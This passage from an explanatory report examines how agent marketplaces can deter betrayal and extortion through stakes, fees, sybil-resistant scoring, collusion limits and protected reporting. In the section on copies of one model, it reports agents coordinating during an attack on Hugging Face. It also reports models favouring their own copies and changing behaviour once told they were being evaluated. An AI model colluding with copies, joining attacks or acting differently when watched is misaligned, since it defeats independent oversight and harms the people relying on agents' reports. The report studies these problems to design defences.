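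Gatta and colleagues use θ = 0.7, f = 0.06, κ^R = 0.05 and v_reset = 0.01, with v at most 1. One betrayal brings in almost as much as twelve periods of fees. With no stake and β = 0.95, the formula makes honesty the better choice at every level of reputation. With β = 0.9, an agent stays honest while v is below about 0.45 and betrays its customers above that. More generally, without a stake, a better reputation increases the temptation to betray whenever θ is greater than f/(1 − β). A marketplace that sends more work to its best-rated agents could therefore make betrayal profitable for them.

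A stake can prevent this. With β = 0.9, a stake of 10 percent of the agent's business removes the temptation at every level of reputation if locking up money costs nothing. If it costs 5 percent per period, the point at which the agent turns dishonest only rises from 0.45 to about 0.90. Leaving aside the cost of quality, deterring an agent that cared nothing about the future would take a stake of at least 59 percent of its business, even if locking up money were free.

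The simple formula makes betrayal look worse for the agent than it often is, because it assumes that an agent never recovers from starting again. Gatta and colleagues therefore also solved the model numerically with reputations that change faster. They found the agent's best choice at each point on a grid of F and M values, and measured the share of points at which it would betray its customers. This share generally shrinks as the stake increases and as agents care more about the future. They chose the numbers for these calculations instead of measuring them in a market, so the direction of the effects is more informative than their size.

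They also found that betrayal is generally less attractive if the agent has to start again under a new name than if it keeps the old name with a lower score. If it keeps the name, the betrayal is one bad rating among many good ones, and the record continues to mature. An agent will switch names to escape its record (whitewashing) only if the new name is better than the damaged one. If a marketplace averages one proven threat into 2,000 excellent reviews, the threatener can keep its name. Proven threats should therefore appear separately from ordinary ratings.

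Stakes also cost honest agents money. A larger stake lowers an agent's profit on each dollar of business, so the agent has less reason to spend on quality. If locking up money is expensive enough, a larger stake can even make betrayal relatively more tempting for an agent with a lot of business. In the slow-moving case, this never turns an honest agent dishonest as long as locking up a dollar costs less than the fee. If it cost more, a large enough stake would make honest work unprofitable. Gatta and colleagues suggest paying interest on stakes or accepting assets that have few other uses.

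### A threatener doesn't need to be trusted

A fraudster has to wait until somebody entrusts it with something, but the stranger who wrote to the clinics needed only a way to send a message and a booking page to flood. It could have had both within minutes of registering. Its expected $45 does not depend on F or M.

Most of the danger from threats comes from new names, because an established agent has the same $45 to gain as a newcomer and much more to lose. In the fraud model, by contrast, the best-regarded agents can be the most tempted, because they can steal the most. The fraud model also applies to threats when an agent needs trust to obtain the means of doing harm. For example, the more access the clinics give a software supplier to their patient records, the more it can demand.

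Some protections against fraud therefore do little against threats. A stake set as a share of an agent's business is close to zero for an extortionist that has no business. *AgentValve* (2026) limits payments to the capacity that honest agents choose to extend, so an attacker gains nothing by adding names. This does little to protect the clinics from the stranger, because they never extended it any capacity.

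Limiting what newly registered agents can do, as suggested earlier for agents without IDs, would help more. If a new agent could make only one booking an hour and write to only three unfamiliar parties a day, an agent that had made threats could not regain everything it had by registering again under a new name. The limits would mainly burden honest newcomers whose work involves contacting many strangers.

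Fewer targets may also believe a threat from a new name. If only one in ten paid, a threat would earn $1 instead of $45. The threatener could make up for this by flooding the booking page for five minutes before sending its demand, though the attack would give the clinics more evidence to report.

### What each remedy costs an honest newcomer

Suppose the clinics' booking service keeps the $30 name but also requires a stake S, which it confiscates if it can prove that the agent made a threat. If it can prove every threat that others trace, a threat stops paying when

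0.3 × (30 + S) > 45

so S has to be more than $120. The service must also hold the stake long enough for targets to complain, or the threatener will withdraw it first.

In practice, the stake would probably have to be larger than $120. Confiscating money should require better evidence than warning other partners does, partly because a false accuser could otherwise threaten to have an honest agent's stake confiscated. If the service can prove only a third of the traced threats, the stake has to exceed $360. A $120 stake is also enough to deter only one threat at a time. Two simultaneous threats earn $90 on average, while the expected loss from forfeiting the name and stake is only $76.50. To deter a hundred simultaneous threats, the stake would have to be about $4,470. The service could instead require a separate deposit of just over $150 for each unfamiliar party an agent contacts, and return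 it after a month without a complaint. But an honest purchasing agent that asked twenty new suppliers for quotes would then have more than $3,000 locked up.

An entry fee is simpler than a stake because nobody has to judge whether a threat took place. Friedman and Resnick consider this an important advantage on the internet, where people often distrust central authorities. But the fee for a new name would have to rise from $30 to just over $150, and honest newcomers would never get the extra $120 back. With a $120 stake, they would lose only the use of the money, which costs $12 a year at 10 percent interest.

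Fees, like deposits, are hardest on people with little money. Friedman and Resnick imagine wealthy players who care about each dollar a hundredth as much as poor players do. With 10 percent turnover, taking part is worth at most about 10 over a player's lifetime. A fee large enough to cancel a wealthy player's gain of 1 from defecting would feel like a loss of at least 100 to a poor player, so poor players would stay out. An extortion business, however, can treat $150 as an operating cost. Sharing the fees among existing members would return some of the money but also encourage people to keep accounts open just to collect their share.

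Waiting periods are probably the worst of these options, although they look fairer because everyone has the same amount of time. If the wait is a month, an honest newcomer that could have earned $500 in that time loses that money. But a threatener can register a hundred names at once, wait once for all of them, and then always have another one ready. Friedman and Resnick call slow registration "clearly wasteful", since nobody gains what the newcomer loses.

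Verifying the principal prevents a known offender from escaping its record by paying $30. A newcomer with the right documents may pay very little, but it gives up some privacy, and people without them can't take part. An offender may still be able to register through a shell company or with somebody else's documents. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* also warns that owners may refuse to take responsibility for what their agents do, so registration should include a signed statement accepting that responsibility.

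| Remedy | Cost to an honest newcomer | Cost to a threatener that others have traced |
|---|---|---|
| Higher entry fee | an extra $120, which it never gets back | just over $150 for the next name |
| One-month wait | a month's income | almost nothing if it has older names ready |
| Stake of just over $120 | use of the money, about $12 a year | the stake and $30 for a new name, if the service can prove the threat |
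| Verified principal | paperwork and some privacy | lost business under its real identity, possible legal action, or the price of a false identity |

*AgentReputation* (2026), a proposal for rating agents that work on software, lists the treatment of agents with no history as an open problem. A service could let newcomers choose between verifying their principal, depositing a stake, and accepting tight limits on what they can do. A student could accept the limits, and a company that wanted to keep its name private could deposit the stake. But threateners would also choose whichever option hindered them least, so each option would have to make threats unprofitable by itself.

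## Can false names and collusion defeat the record?

An operator can run hundreds of names at once and pass them off as independent participants, which is called a sybil attack. A threatener can use this against a public record in three ways. It can have its false names praise the name it trades under, have them file many invented complaints against a rival, or spread its threats over so many names that none of them gets a bad record.

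Praise is of limited use to the stranger who wrote to the dental clinics, because targets may pay a threatener they don't trust. Spreading threats across several names is much more useful. Suppose the clinics' booking service excludes a name after three complaints, since one or two might be mistaken or malicious. If the stranger abandons each name after two threats, no name can collect three complaints. Two threats earn $90 on average and a name costs $30, so the stranger makes $60 per name. It can earn more from each name by keeping it until the third complaint. If 30 percent of threats lead to a complaint, that takes ten threats on average, which bring in $450.

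The service could exclude names after a single complaint, which would reduce a threatener's earnings per name from $450 to $150. But if it doesn't verify complaints, anyone could get a rival excluded by buying one $30 name. Each additional complaint required costs a false accuser another $30 but lets a threatener earn another $150 per name. While names are this cheap, no threshold works well against both attacks.

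### Why false names are hard to rule out

*The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) credits John Douceur with first identifying the sybil attack. Douceur argued in 2002 that a network cannot rule out false names unless it has a central authority or makes unrealistic assumptions about its members' resources.

He starts from the fact that a computer on a network knows the others only through their messages. If no authority vouches for them, it can test whether two names belong to two machines only by setting tasks that one machine couldn't do for both. For example, it could give each name a hard puzzle and a short deadline. But a machine with a hundred times the minimum computing power needed to solve one puzzle in time can solve a hundred, so it can pass for a hundred participants. The tests must also happen at the same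 time, or one machine can pass them one after another under different names.

Asking accepted participants to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem of false names. If a newcomer needs five participants to vouch for it, an attacker that gets five false names accepted can use them to admit any number of others.

Neither condition seems achievable in an open agent ecosystem. An operator can rent a hundred times its usual computing power for an hour, and a marketplace can't make every agent in the world solve a puzzle at the same time. Most services therefore depend on some authority, even if only implicitly. For instance, a website that asks for a phone number relies on phone companies to keep numbers scarce.

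### Why a neutral scoring rule can't be safe

A record might be safe even if nobody can prevent false names, as long as its scoring rule gives operators nothing to gain from using them. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, worked out which rules have this property.

They treat a record as a network. Each agent is a point, and an arrow from one agent to another carries a number for how much the first trusts the second. A scoring rule uses the network to give every agent a score. The rule is symmetric if scores depend only on the arrows and their numbers, so that renaming the agents doesn't change any agent's score. Adding up each agent's ratings is a symmetric rule, and so is PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages by the links between them.

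An attacker in this model can create any number of names and any ratings among them, but it can't create ratings from agents it doesn't control. "Sybilproof" then has two meanings:

- A rule is value-sybilproof if none of the attacker's names can get a higher score than the attacker would have had under a single name.
- A rule is rank-sybilproof if none of the attacker's names can draw level with or overtake an agent that used to rank above it.

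Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric rule is rank-sybilproof, except trivial rules that give everyone the same score. The proof works by copying the whole network. Suppose a record has fifty agents, with an excellent supplier at the top and the stranger at the bottom. The stranger registers fifty new names and has them rate one another exactly as the original fifty do. A symmetric rule ignores labels, so it must give the supplier and the supplier's copy the same score. Because the stranger controls that copy, the stranger has moved from last place to joint first without receiving a genuine rating.

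Copying the whole network would cost $1,500 at $30 per name, but an attacker may not need to copy all of it. *Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides by Loiseau (2016), includes a stronger version of the theorem, which shows that no symmetric rule is rank-sybilproof even against attackers who may add only one name. Each such rule has some network in which one extra name helps an attacker, though it need not help every attacker in every network.

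### Measuring trust from the reader's position

The theorem does not apply to a rule that starts from a particular agent, such as whoever is reading the record. The reader is in only one half of the copied network, so the two halves are no longer interchangeable.

Suppose the clinics rate their trust in a supplier, A, at 3, and A rates its trust in another agent, T, at 2. A rating might be how many hundreds of dollars one party would risk on another. If T's score is the sum of the ratings it has received, its score is 2. T then creates ten false names that each rate it 10, which raises its score to 102.

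The maximum-flow rule treats each rating as a pipe that can carry that much trust, and T's score is the most trust that can flow from the clinics to T. Before the attack, 3 units can flow from the clinics to A, but only 2 can continue to T, so T's score is 2. The false names add ten wide pipes into T, but the only trust that can enter those pipes has already passed through T, so the score stays at 2.

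| Rule | T's score before the attack | T's score after adding ten false names |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of ratings received | 2 | 102 |
| Maximum flow from the clinics | 2 | 2 |

The maximum-flow rule is therefore value-sybilproof. According to Loiseau, however, it isn't rank-sybilproof, because T can overtake a rival by lowering the rival's score. Suppose A trusts T's rival R at 1, and T trusts R at 2. R receives 1 directly from A and 2 through T, so its score of 3 beats T's score of 2. If T moves its rating of R to a false name that nobody trusts, R loses the flow through T and its score falls to 1, while T's stays at 2.

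PathRank avoids this by ranking agents by their shortest path from the reader, where stronger trust makes a step shorter. An agent that ranks above T is closer to the reader than T is, so its shortest path can't run through T, and nothing T does can lengthen it. Loiseau lists PathRank as both value-sybilproof and rank-sybilproof. But PathRank uses only the evidence on that path, so an agent with a hundred satisfied customers might score no better than an agent with one.

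### One score for each name, or one for all of them?

Neither kind of sybilproofness stops an operator from spreading threats across several names. If T vouches for each of its ten false names at 10, each has a flow of 2 from the clinics. None of them scores higher than T, so the rule remains value-sybilproof. But T now has eleven names that the clinics trust at 2 each, for a combined score of 22.

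Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, study this combined score in networks whose members do work for one another. They compare the total gain of all the attacker's names with what the attacker earned by genuine work. They call an attack "strongly beneficial" if it brings a gain without any genuine work, or if the ratio of gain to work grows without limit as the attacker adds names. Maximum flow allows such attacks. Stannat and colleagues also describe maximum flow as rank-sybilproof, but the example with R shows that it isn't if an attacker can lower other agents' scores.

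Stannat and colleagues also revisit an argument by Seuken and Parkes that any rule with three reasonable-looking properties lets an attacker consume unlimited work in return for none. The properties are that scores don't depend on labels, that inactive agents don't affect anyone's score, and that an agent at the end of a chain of recorded work always gets some credit. Stannat and colleagues found that this result no longer holds once the attacker's genuine work is counted against its gains, and they report that Seuken and Parkes agreed. They also set out conditions under which an attacker that wants unlimited work has to contribute unlimited work itself. An agent that makes threats would then have to do genuine work for each believable name.

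The clinics could deal with the problem more directly by calculating a single flow to all unfamiliar names. T's eleven names would then share the 2 units that A's trust allows them. If each unit let a stranger send the clinics one message per day, T could send two, however many names it used.

Complaints could work the same way. If T's ten false names all accuse R of making threats, their complaints have a combined weight of 20 if the clinics weigh each accuser separately, but at most 2 if they weigh the accusers together.

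The drawback of all these rules is that an agent's trust score depends on who is checking it. A chain of physiotherapists that has never dealt with A gives T a score of 0 while the clinics give it 2, so a marketplace can't publish one list of scores for everyone. Newcomers start at 0 with everybody, and a record that tracks only trust doesn't distinguish them from known threateners. Complaints from unknown parties also count for nothing. If the stranger threatens a small bakery that nobody near the clinics has dealt with, the bakery's true report carries less weight than ten lies from T's false names.

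### Ratings that go round in circles

Other designs try to keep a single public score. EigenTrust, developed for file-sharing networks, gives more weight to ratings from agents that are themselves well rated. An agent's score is the share of time a hypothetical visitor would spend with it. The visitor follows ratings from agent to agent at random, but occasionally returns to a few agents that the designers chose to trust in advance.

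Returning the visitor to trusted agents makes it harder for false names to attract it, but they can still keep it for a while once it arrives. Suppose the visitor returns to a trusted agent, P, on one move in five. P recommends only A, A divides its recommendation equally between P and T, and T recommends only P. A's score is 38 percent and T's is 15 percent. T then creates a false name, and T and the false name recommend only each other. A visitor that reaches T now moves back and forth between them until its next return to P. T's score rises to 26 percent and A's falls to 24 percent, so T outranks the agent that recommends it.

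The computer scientist Jonathan Traupman disputes the claim that EigenTrust resists false names and collusion. One remedy is to count only whether the visitor reaches an agent before returning to the trusted agents, P, so that repeat visits add nothing. But somebody still has to choose the trusted agents, and in a market with many developers, each will probably prefer its own.

Other defences look for false names by examining the network of who vouches for whom. They assume that an attacker can freely connect its names to one another but can persuade only a few honest participants to vouch for any of them. A large cluster with only a few links to the rest of the network is therefore suspicious, and a service can limit the weight it gives to the cluster's members.

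That assumption is more plausible for people than for agents. A person may think before accepting a stranger as a friend, but a supplier's agent might automatically give a good rating to every customer that pays on time. An attacker could then buy links with a series of $5 orders. A rating should count as trust in this sense only if the agent that gives it loses something when the rating turns out to be wrong.

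A different approach limits the damage from bad participants instead of identifying them. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) proposes a protocol that lets honest users interact reliably while limiting the harm each malicious user can do. But a per-user limit offers little protection against an operator that can register as a thousand users.

### What a second name costs, and what it earns

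Economists often treat false names as an investment. Older work on sybil attacks tended to assume that one attacker could create names cheaply and that everyone else was honest. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna instead assume that every participant decides how many names to use and pays for each one.

In their simplest example, participants compete for a reward of 10, and each name has the same chance of winning. A participant with x names, facing y names that belong to others, expects to earn

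10·x/(x + y) − c·x

where c is the cost of a name. If others have three names and each name costs 0.1, one name earns 2.4 and two names earn 3.8. The participant does best with fourteen, which earn about 6.8. A second name stops paying only if names cost more than 1.5, or 15 percent of the whole prize. Even honest people therefore have a reason to use false names if a badly designed marketplace rewards them for it, and a threatener's names are then harder to find among all the others.

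Mazorra Roig and Della Penna describe an alternative to expensive names called "pie shrinking with crowding", in which the total reward falls as more names claim it. If names are free, the reward per name has to fall by at least half whenever another name joins. Otherwise, a participant could gain by claiming twice. If a lone participant gets 10, four honest participants get at most 1.25 each and ten get about 0.02 each. The rule removes the reason to cheat, but with ten participants it also removes about 98% of the total reward.

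Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024) found in *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms* that false names also limit how a market can allocate a single item. They consider rules that always allocate the item, treat participants alike, charge nothing to those who bid zero, and give nobody a reason to add a name or misstate what the item is worth to them. Only a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, meets all these conditions. A lottery would reward false names because each extra name would add a chance of winning, whereas an extra bid in a second-price auction can only raise the bidder's own price.

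A marketplace that gave newcomers some jobs at random to help them would therefore encourage false names. Pan and colleagues find that some lotteries are still possible if extra names only have to be unprofitable on average, assuming that everyone else is honest.

Software can also make false names more powerful. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna show that some rules that are safe against ordinary false names fail when an operator can credibly commit each name to a strategy in advance. An operator can make such commitments with programs on a public ledger, because others can read the code.

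It is harder to measure how much manipulation is already happening. The bulk registrations on ERC-8004 show that names are easy to get, but not how much of the feedback is false, since a company can have honest reasons to register a hundred agents. Researchers would have to check who funded the reviewers' accounts, whether the reviewers ever rated anyone else, and whether a real purchase came before each review. Even these checks would miss collusion among separate companies that really do buy from one another.

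### Collusion between real parties

A service can stop sybil attacks, in which one operator poses as many, by verifying every operator and allowing each one a single name. Ten real operators who have genuine identity documents and have paid their own deposits can still collude by praising one another, accusing the same rival, or taking turns making threats so that each stays below the limit of three complaints.

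Maximum flow limits collusion better than identity checks do. Suppose the clinics also trust a second supplier, B, at 4, and B trusts another agent, U, at 1. If U vouches for T, 1 unit of trust can reach T through U, which raises T's score from 2 to 3. The score can't rise further unless outsiders trust the ring more, no matter how highly T and U rate each other.

Pan and colleagues note that colluders, unlike false names controlled by one operator, usually want different things. Colluders have to agree on how to divide the profits, and any of them may cheat the others or talk. For example, an affiliate of the ransomware group ALPHV accused the group of keeping the affiliate's share. A service could therefore offer to return an operator's deposit if the operator exposes the rest of its ring. This would not work against false names, because an operator has no reason to inform on itself.

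It can also be impossible to guard fully against both false names and collusion. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2020) prove this in *Sybil-proof Answer Querying Mechanism* for networks that pass on questions. Someone asks a question, each agent that can't answer forwards it to its contacts, and the agents on the path that leads to the answer receive rewards. The proof assumes that all agents on this path, and no others, are rewarded, and that the amount depends only on an agent's position and the length of the path.

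The following payments satisfy these assumptions and come from a family of rules that Zhang and colleagues propose.

| Names on the path | First name gets | Second name gets | Third name gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 | – | – | $90 |
| 2 | $30 | $60 | – | $90 |
| 3 | $10 | $20 | $40 | $70 |

An agent that answers alone gets $90. It gains nothing by posing as two agents and loses $20 by posing as three, so the rule is sybil-proof. But three real agents, who would earn $70 between them by answering separately, can collude by posing as one and share $90.

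Changing the amounts doesn't help. Write x(j, n) for the payment to the agent in position j on a path of n agents. If splitting one name into two must never pay, applying this condition twice gives

x(1, 1) ≥ x(1, 3) + 2·x(2, 3) + x(3, 3)

If three agents must never gain by posing as one, then

x(1, 1) ≤ x(1, 3) + x(2, 3) + x(3, 3)

Both can be true only if the middle agent's payment, x(2, 3), is zero, which the assumptions rule out. If zero payments were allowed, the only rules that work would pay the first agent and the one with the answer, but no one between them. The table shows that a rule can be sybil-proof and also prevent collusion between just two agents.

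The theorem concerns rewards for answers, and its colluders merge their identities instead of lying about others, so it doesn't prove that every reputation system faces the same choice. But a service that paid agents to help trace a threat back through a chain of intermediaries would have almost the same problem. If it paid every agent in the chain, it would encourage agents either to invent intermediaries or to make secret agreements with real ones.

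### Do ten copies count as ten witnesses?

Agents from ten separate companies may all run on the same model. They aren't false names, because no single party controls them. But even if nobody arranges for them to collude, their reports may agree for reasons unrelated to the truth.

The simplest reason is that agents can make the same mistake. Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of misreading a blunt but innocent payment reminder as a threat. If three agents judge the reminder independently, the chance that all three report it is one in a thousand. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, the chance is one in ten. If they share a judgment half the time and judge independently otherwise, the chance is about one in twenty, which is still fifty times higher than for fully independent agents.

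Copies of an agent might also side with one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had coordinated during an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) give several possible explanations for such behaviour. The agents might have valued the group's success for its own sake, or each might have expected similar agents to advance its own goals. Similar agents might also find it easier to coordinate, for example by guessing where the others would leave messages. Unlike an agent that helps copies because they share its goals, an agent that values the group should keep helping a copy when their interests conflict.

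Perrault and Wilder tried to separate these explanations in a simulation. Models earned fictional credits by doing tasks, paid 10 credits per round for upkeep, and faced shutdown if their balance fell below zero. Each round, a model chose between packages that gave different amounts of credit or different tasks to itself and another model. The researchers varied how they described the other model and whether future partners would see the choice.

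GPT-5.6 Sol valued another model's credits as highly as its own if the other model was described as its "continuation", its "fork" or a model with similar goals. It often accepted shutdown so that a continuation could receive 10,000 extra credits but almost never did so for a fork, although the two descriptions differed only in that word. GLM 5.3 behaved broadly the same way. Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly every recipient, whether or not it was a copy, but less so to a model that spent its spare credits on video games.

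When the researchers told the models that the scenario was an evaluation, which would run many times and score each model by its average credits, Claude Fable 5.1 began to favour its own copies. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became more selfish, even towards copies. Those two were also more generous to others when future partners could see their choices. Reputation systems are usually meant to encourage such generosity, but the same motive could lead agents to exchange favourable reviews.

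The experiment never required a model to lie for a copy, so it can't show how often one would. The setting was plainly artificial, and Perrault and Wilder warn that small changes in wording can greatly change how current models behave. Still, the results count against assuming either that copies will always cover for each other or that they are as independent as strangers.

A sensible record would count separate incidents separately, even when copies of one model report them, and have a different model or a person check how the agents interpreted them. If the stranger threatens ten clinics whose agents all run on the same model, there should be ten complaints because there were ten threats. But if ten copies read one message and all call it a threat, they add little to what the first one reported. Counting all copies of a model as one witness would discard too much. It would treat these two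 cases alike, and because a few model families are behind most agents, it might leave the whole market with a handful of witnesses.

### What each defence assumes

| Defence | What has to be true | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| One name for each verified party | the registrar checks carefully, and people don't sell their identities | rings of real parties |
| A fee or deposit for each name | a name costs more than an attacker can earn with it | well-funded attackers, while poor newcomers stay out |
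| Maximum flow from the reader, one score per name | honest agents vouch only for agents they have reason to trust | threats spread over many names |
| One flow shared by all unfamiliar names | the same | a few threats, while true complaints from strangers count for little |
| Agents that designers trust in advance, as in EigenTrust | somebody can choose them well, and everyone accepts the choice | false names that pass ratings among themselves |
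| Discounts for copies of one model | the record knows which model each agent uses | operators that disguise the model, or use several |

For threats, a shared limit on messages from unfamiliar names looks like the most promising of these defences. It restricts how many targets an operator can reach even if nobody discovers which names belong to it. The same kind of limit works less well for complaints, because the targets of extortion are often strangers to whoever reads the record. A booking service could instead exclude a name only when a complaint includes a threat signed with that name's key. A complaint from a single honest target would then be enough, and false accusers without such a message would fail however many of them there were.

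## How can threats be reported without reports becoming a weapon?

A rule that acts only on threats signed with the threatener's own key would stop most invented complaints, but it does nothing about unsigned or unreported threats. The stranger wrote to the dental clinics privately, so no supplier will hear about it unless the clinics complain. Making it easier to complain would reveal more threats. But if a complaint can drive away an agent's customers, it would also make it easier for others to extort the agent by threatening to complain.

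### Why most threats go unrecorded

A target that has paid has several reasons not to report the threat. The threatener can still harm it, and other extortionists could learn from a public report that it pays. Where such payments are illegal, reporting the threat also means admitting that it broke the law. A target that refused has less to hide, and if the threatener retaliates, for example by flooding its booking page, it has damage to explain. In experiments by Smith and colleagues, agents usually mentioned the coercion when they rejected a request but hardly ever when they approved one.

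Suppose targets report 10 percent of threats when they pay and 50 percent when they refuse. If half of all targets pay, others learn of 30 percent of threats, the figure used so far. But 80 percent of targets pay the feared threatener from the earlier example, so others learn of only 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18 percent of its threats. It earns $76 per threat, so the record deters it only if it has more than $422 of other business at risk, compared with $150 for an ordinary threatener. If every target paid, the threshold would be $1,000.

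Reports from targets that paid would help the most. Targets that refuse the feared threatener now complain half the time. If they always complained, the threshold would fall from $422 to $271. If instead targets that paid also complained half the time, it would fall to $152.

Agents may also fail to report misconduct because nobody reminds them to. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) describes pilot runs of a simulated contest between chatbots in which agents rarely considered reporting an opponent, even when its answer clearly broke the rules. The researchers then told every agent to think about whether it should report anything its last opponent had done.

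An operator can go further and make reporting automatic. The clinics could set up their purchasing agent to forward any message that combines a demand with a warning of harm, and to do so before deciding whether to pay. They would make this choice before anyone threatened them, and a threatener could no longer bargain for their silence.

Threateners can respond by making their threats deniable. "Booking pages like yours get a lot of fake traffic, and our protection plan costs $100" could be a sales pitch. Suppose only 30 percent of targets pay a threat this vague, so it earns $23 instead of $45, but the chance of exposure falls from 0.3 to 0.05. The threatener must then have more than $460 at risk to be deterred, three times as much as before.

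A threat can only be so vague, because the target has to understand it. If an ordinary purchasing agent can work out what the message means, a checker running a similar model probably can too. A threatener that splits the threat into parts is harder to catch. It could flood the target's page with traffic for five minutes from an unknown address, then send a polite, signed offer of protection under its usual name.

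### What a target can prove

If the stranger signed its threat, the clinics can show the signature to anyone as proof. Many secure channels don't provide such proof. In ordinary encrypted web traffic, both sides share the keys that protect the conversation. The clinics can be sure that the message came from the other end of the connection, but they can't prove it to a third party, because they could have made up any line of a saved transcript.

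In 2016, Facebook introduced a compromise called message franking for encrypted chats. The sender's software attaches a sealed fingerprint to each message, and the platform stamps the fingerprint but can't read the message. To report a message, the recipient sends its text to the platform, which checks it against the stamped fingerprint. Recipients can therefore prove to the platform what a sender wrote, while conversations stay private unless someone reports them.

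Genuine messages can still mislead if the accuser leaves out the context. A rival might ask a supplier's agent to write a sample extortion letter for staff training, then submit the signed reply as evidence of a threat. Agents can guard against this by including a fingerprint of the preceding conversation in every message they sign, which would reveal that earlier messages are missing.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
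|---|---|---|
| Signed message | which key signed the text, and for whom if the text names the recipient | who decided to send it, and what came before it |
| Signed message linked to earlier ones | the same, and whether the accuser left out part of the exchange | anything said through another channel |
| The booking service's logs | that a flood of fake bookings took place, and when | who ordered it |
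| Payment record | that money went to a certain account | why the target paid |
| Separate reports from unconnected targets | a pattern that one accuser could not easily invent | whether the accusers are really unconnected |

A third party can combine this evidence. If the booking service finds a signed demand at 10:00, a refusal at 10:20 and a flood at 11:00, the three together make a much stronger case than any one alone. Somebody else could still have seen the demand and flooded the page to frame the sender, but few people would have both known about the demand and had a reason to do that.

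### Letting targets report in confidence

More targets might report threats if the threatener could not find out who had complained. The clinics could send their evidence to the booking service, which would restrict the stranger's account without naming the clinics. But if the stranger had threatened no one else that week, it would still know who had complained.

The service could wait until several targets had complained about the same operator. Callisto, an American service for survivors of sexual assault, similarly connects people who have named the same perpetrator. Waiting gives the threatener more time to make threats. If others learn of 18 percent of its threats, the feared threatener will make about 17 on average before the third report and earn about $1,270. If confidentiality persuades half of all targets to report, the threatener will make six on average and earn $456. That is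 close to the $422 it would earn if the service acted on the first report but only 18 percent of threats came to light, and the service would have three reports to compare instead of one.

Confidential reports make it harder for an innocent agent to defend itself, since it can't explain a message it isn't shown. A service could reasonably limit an agent's messages on the basis of confidential reports, but show the agent the evidence before confiscating its money or publishing an accusation.

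### How eBay sellers punished honest ratings

Before 2007, eBay let the buyer and seller in each transaction rate each other as positive, neutral or negative, and published each rating immediately. A seller who got a bad rating could therefore retaliate by giving the buyer one. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined about 700,000 transactions from seven countries and found strong signs that sellers did this.

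The correlation between the buyer's and seller's ratings was 0.35 when the seller rated first and 0.88 when the buyer did. When both ratings were bad (counting neutral and later withdrawn ratings as bad), the seller had rated second more than 85 percent of the time. Sellers who gave a negative rating typically did so within a day of receiving a negative one, but took about three days after receiving a positive one.

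Sellers on eBay could also use retaliation to get complaints removed. eBay removed ratings if both sides agreed to withdraw them, so a seller could give a complaining buyer a negative rating, then offer to withdraw it if the buyer withdrew the complaint.

Both sides rated each other badly in less than 1.2 percent of the cases in which both left feedback. But fear of retaliation apparently distorted many more ratings, because buyers kept quiet or waited for the seller to rate first. In the sample, 67 percent of users with any feedback had a perfect record, although Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21 percent of transactions. As in the chain-store model, rare retaliation can be a sign that the fear of it is keeping people from acting.

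An experiment tested two remedies in a laboratory market with 192 students. In each of 60 rounds, buyers bid for a good and the seller then chose what quality to deliver. Buyers paid automatically, so a seller had no honest reason to give a buyer a bad rating. One remedy kept both ratings hidden until the rating period ended. The other kept the open ratings and let buyers add a second rating that the seller could not see before responding.

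Hiding both ratings reduced the share of buyers who left feedback from about 80 to 68 percent, and the share of sellers from 60 to 34 percent. The additional one-way rating barely changed how often people left feedback, and it raised the total gains from trade by 27 percent. Hiding both ratings raised the gains by 16 percent, but that increase could easily have been due to chance.

eBay adopted the one-way ratings in 2007, and showed only their averages, once a seller had at least ten. Some buyers used them to complain in secret. Among those who gave the lowest score, about 15 percent gave the same seller a positive public rating. Sellers retaliated with a negative rating in 0.4 percent of these cases, compared with 46.8 percent when the buyer's public rating was negative.

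A public record of threats should let an accused agent answer a complaint, but not retaliate by damaging the accuser's record. In 2008, eBay went further and allowed sellers to give buyers only positive ratings. This protected buyers who complained honestly, but also buyers who used complaints to extort sellers.

### Extortion by bad review

Even before the change, Bolton and colleagues had heard of buyers blackmailing sellers over feedback, but they thought seller misconduct was the larger problem. A customer can threaten to write a bad review unless the seller gives a discount, and a competitor can post dozens of fake reviews and charge for removing them.

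A customer who writes "refund the broken chair or I'll tell people about it" is not necessarily making a threat in the sense used here. A truthful review would leave the seller worse off than if the two had never met, but the customer may have a separate reason to write it, which is to warn others. Someone who invents a review usually has no reason to write it other than to pressure the seller.

Large platforms now have rules against coercion involving reviews. eBay prohibits buyers from threatening bad feedback to get something the listing didn't promise, and Airbnb prohibits hosts and guests from using threats to influence reviews. In late 2025, Google introduced a form for businesses to report people who post bad reviews on Google Maps and demand money. A US Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 also covers pressure from businesses on reviewers, such as groundless legal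 threats to get a customer's review removed.

These rules are easiest to enforce when the extortionist makes the demand through the platform's own messages. If a competitor writes "pay $100 or we'll report you for extortion", the supplier can forward the signed message to the platform as evidence. If the competitor makes the demand by phone, the platform has only the two parties' conflicting accounts.

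An unfounded threat to complain works better the more often enforcers believe false complaints. Suppose exclusion would cost a supplier $2,000 and the booking service upholds one false complaint in ten. A false complaint then costs the supplier $200 on average, so it is worth paying $100 to prevent one. If the service upheld fewer than one in twenty, refusing would be cheaper. A harsher sanction lets an extortionist demand more, unless the service also becomes more accurate.

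### False claims against a deposit

Deposits create a similar risk. In the previous example, deterring a hundred simultaneous threats took a stake of about $4,470. If one false claim in twenty succeeds, an honest agent with that stake loses $223.50 on average from a false claim, so it would do better to pay a $100 demand than face the claim. If the agent instead posted a separate $150 deposit for each unfamiliar party it contacted, an accuser could claim only the deposit for its own contact, and a false claim would cost the agent $7.50 on average.

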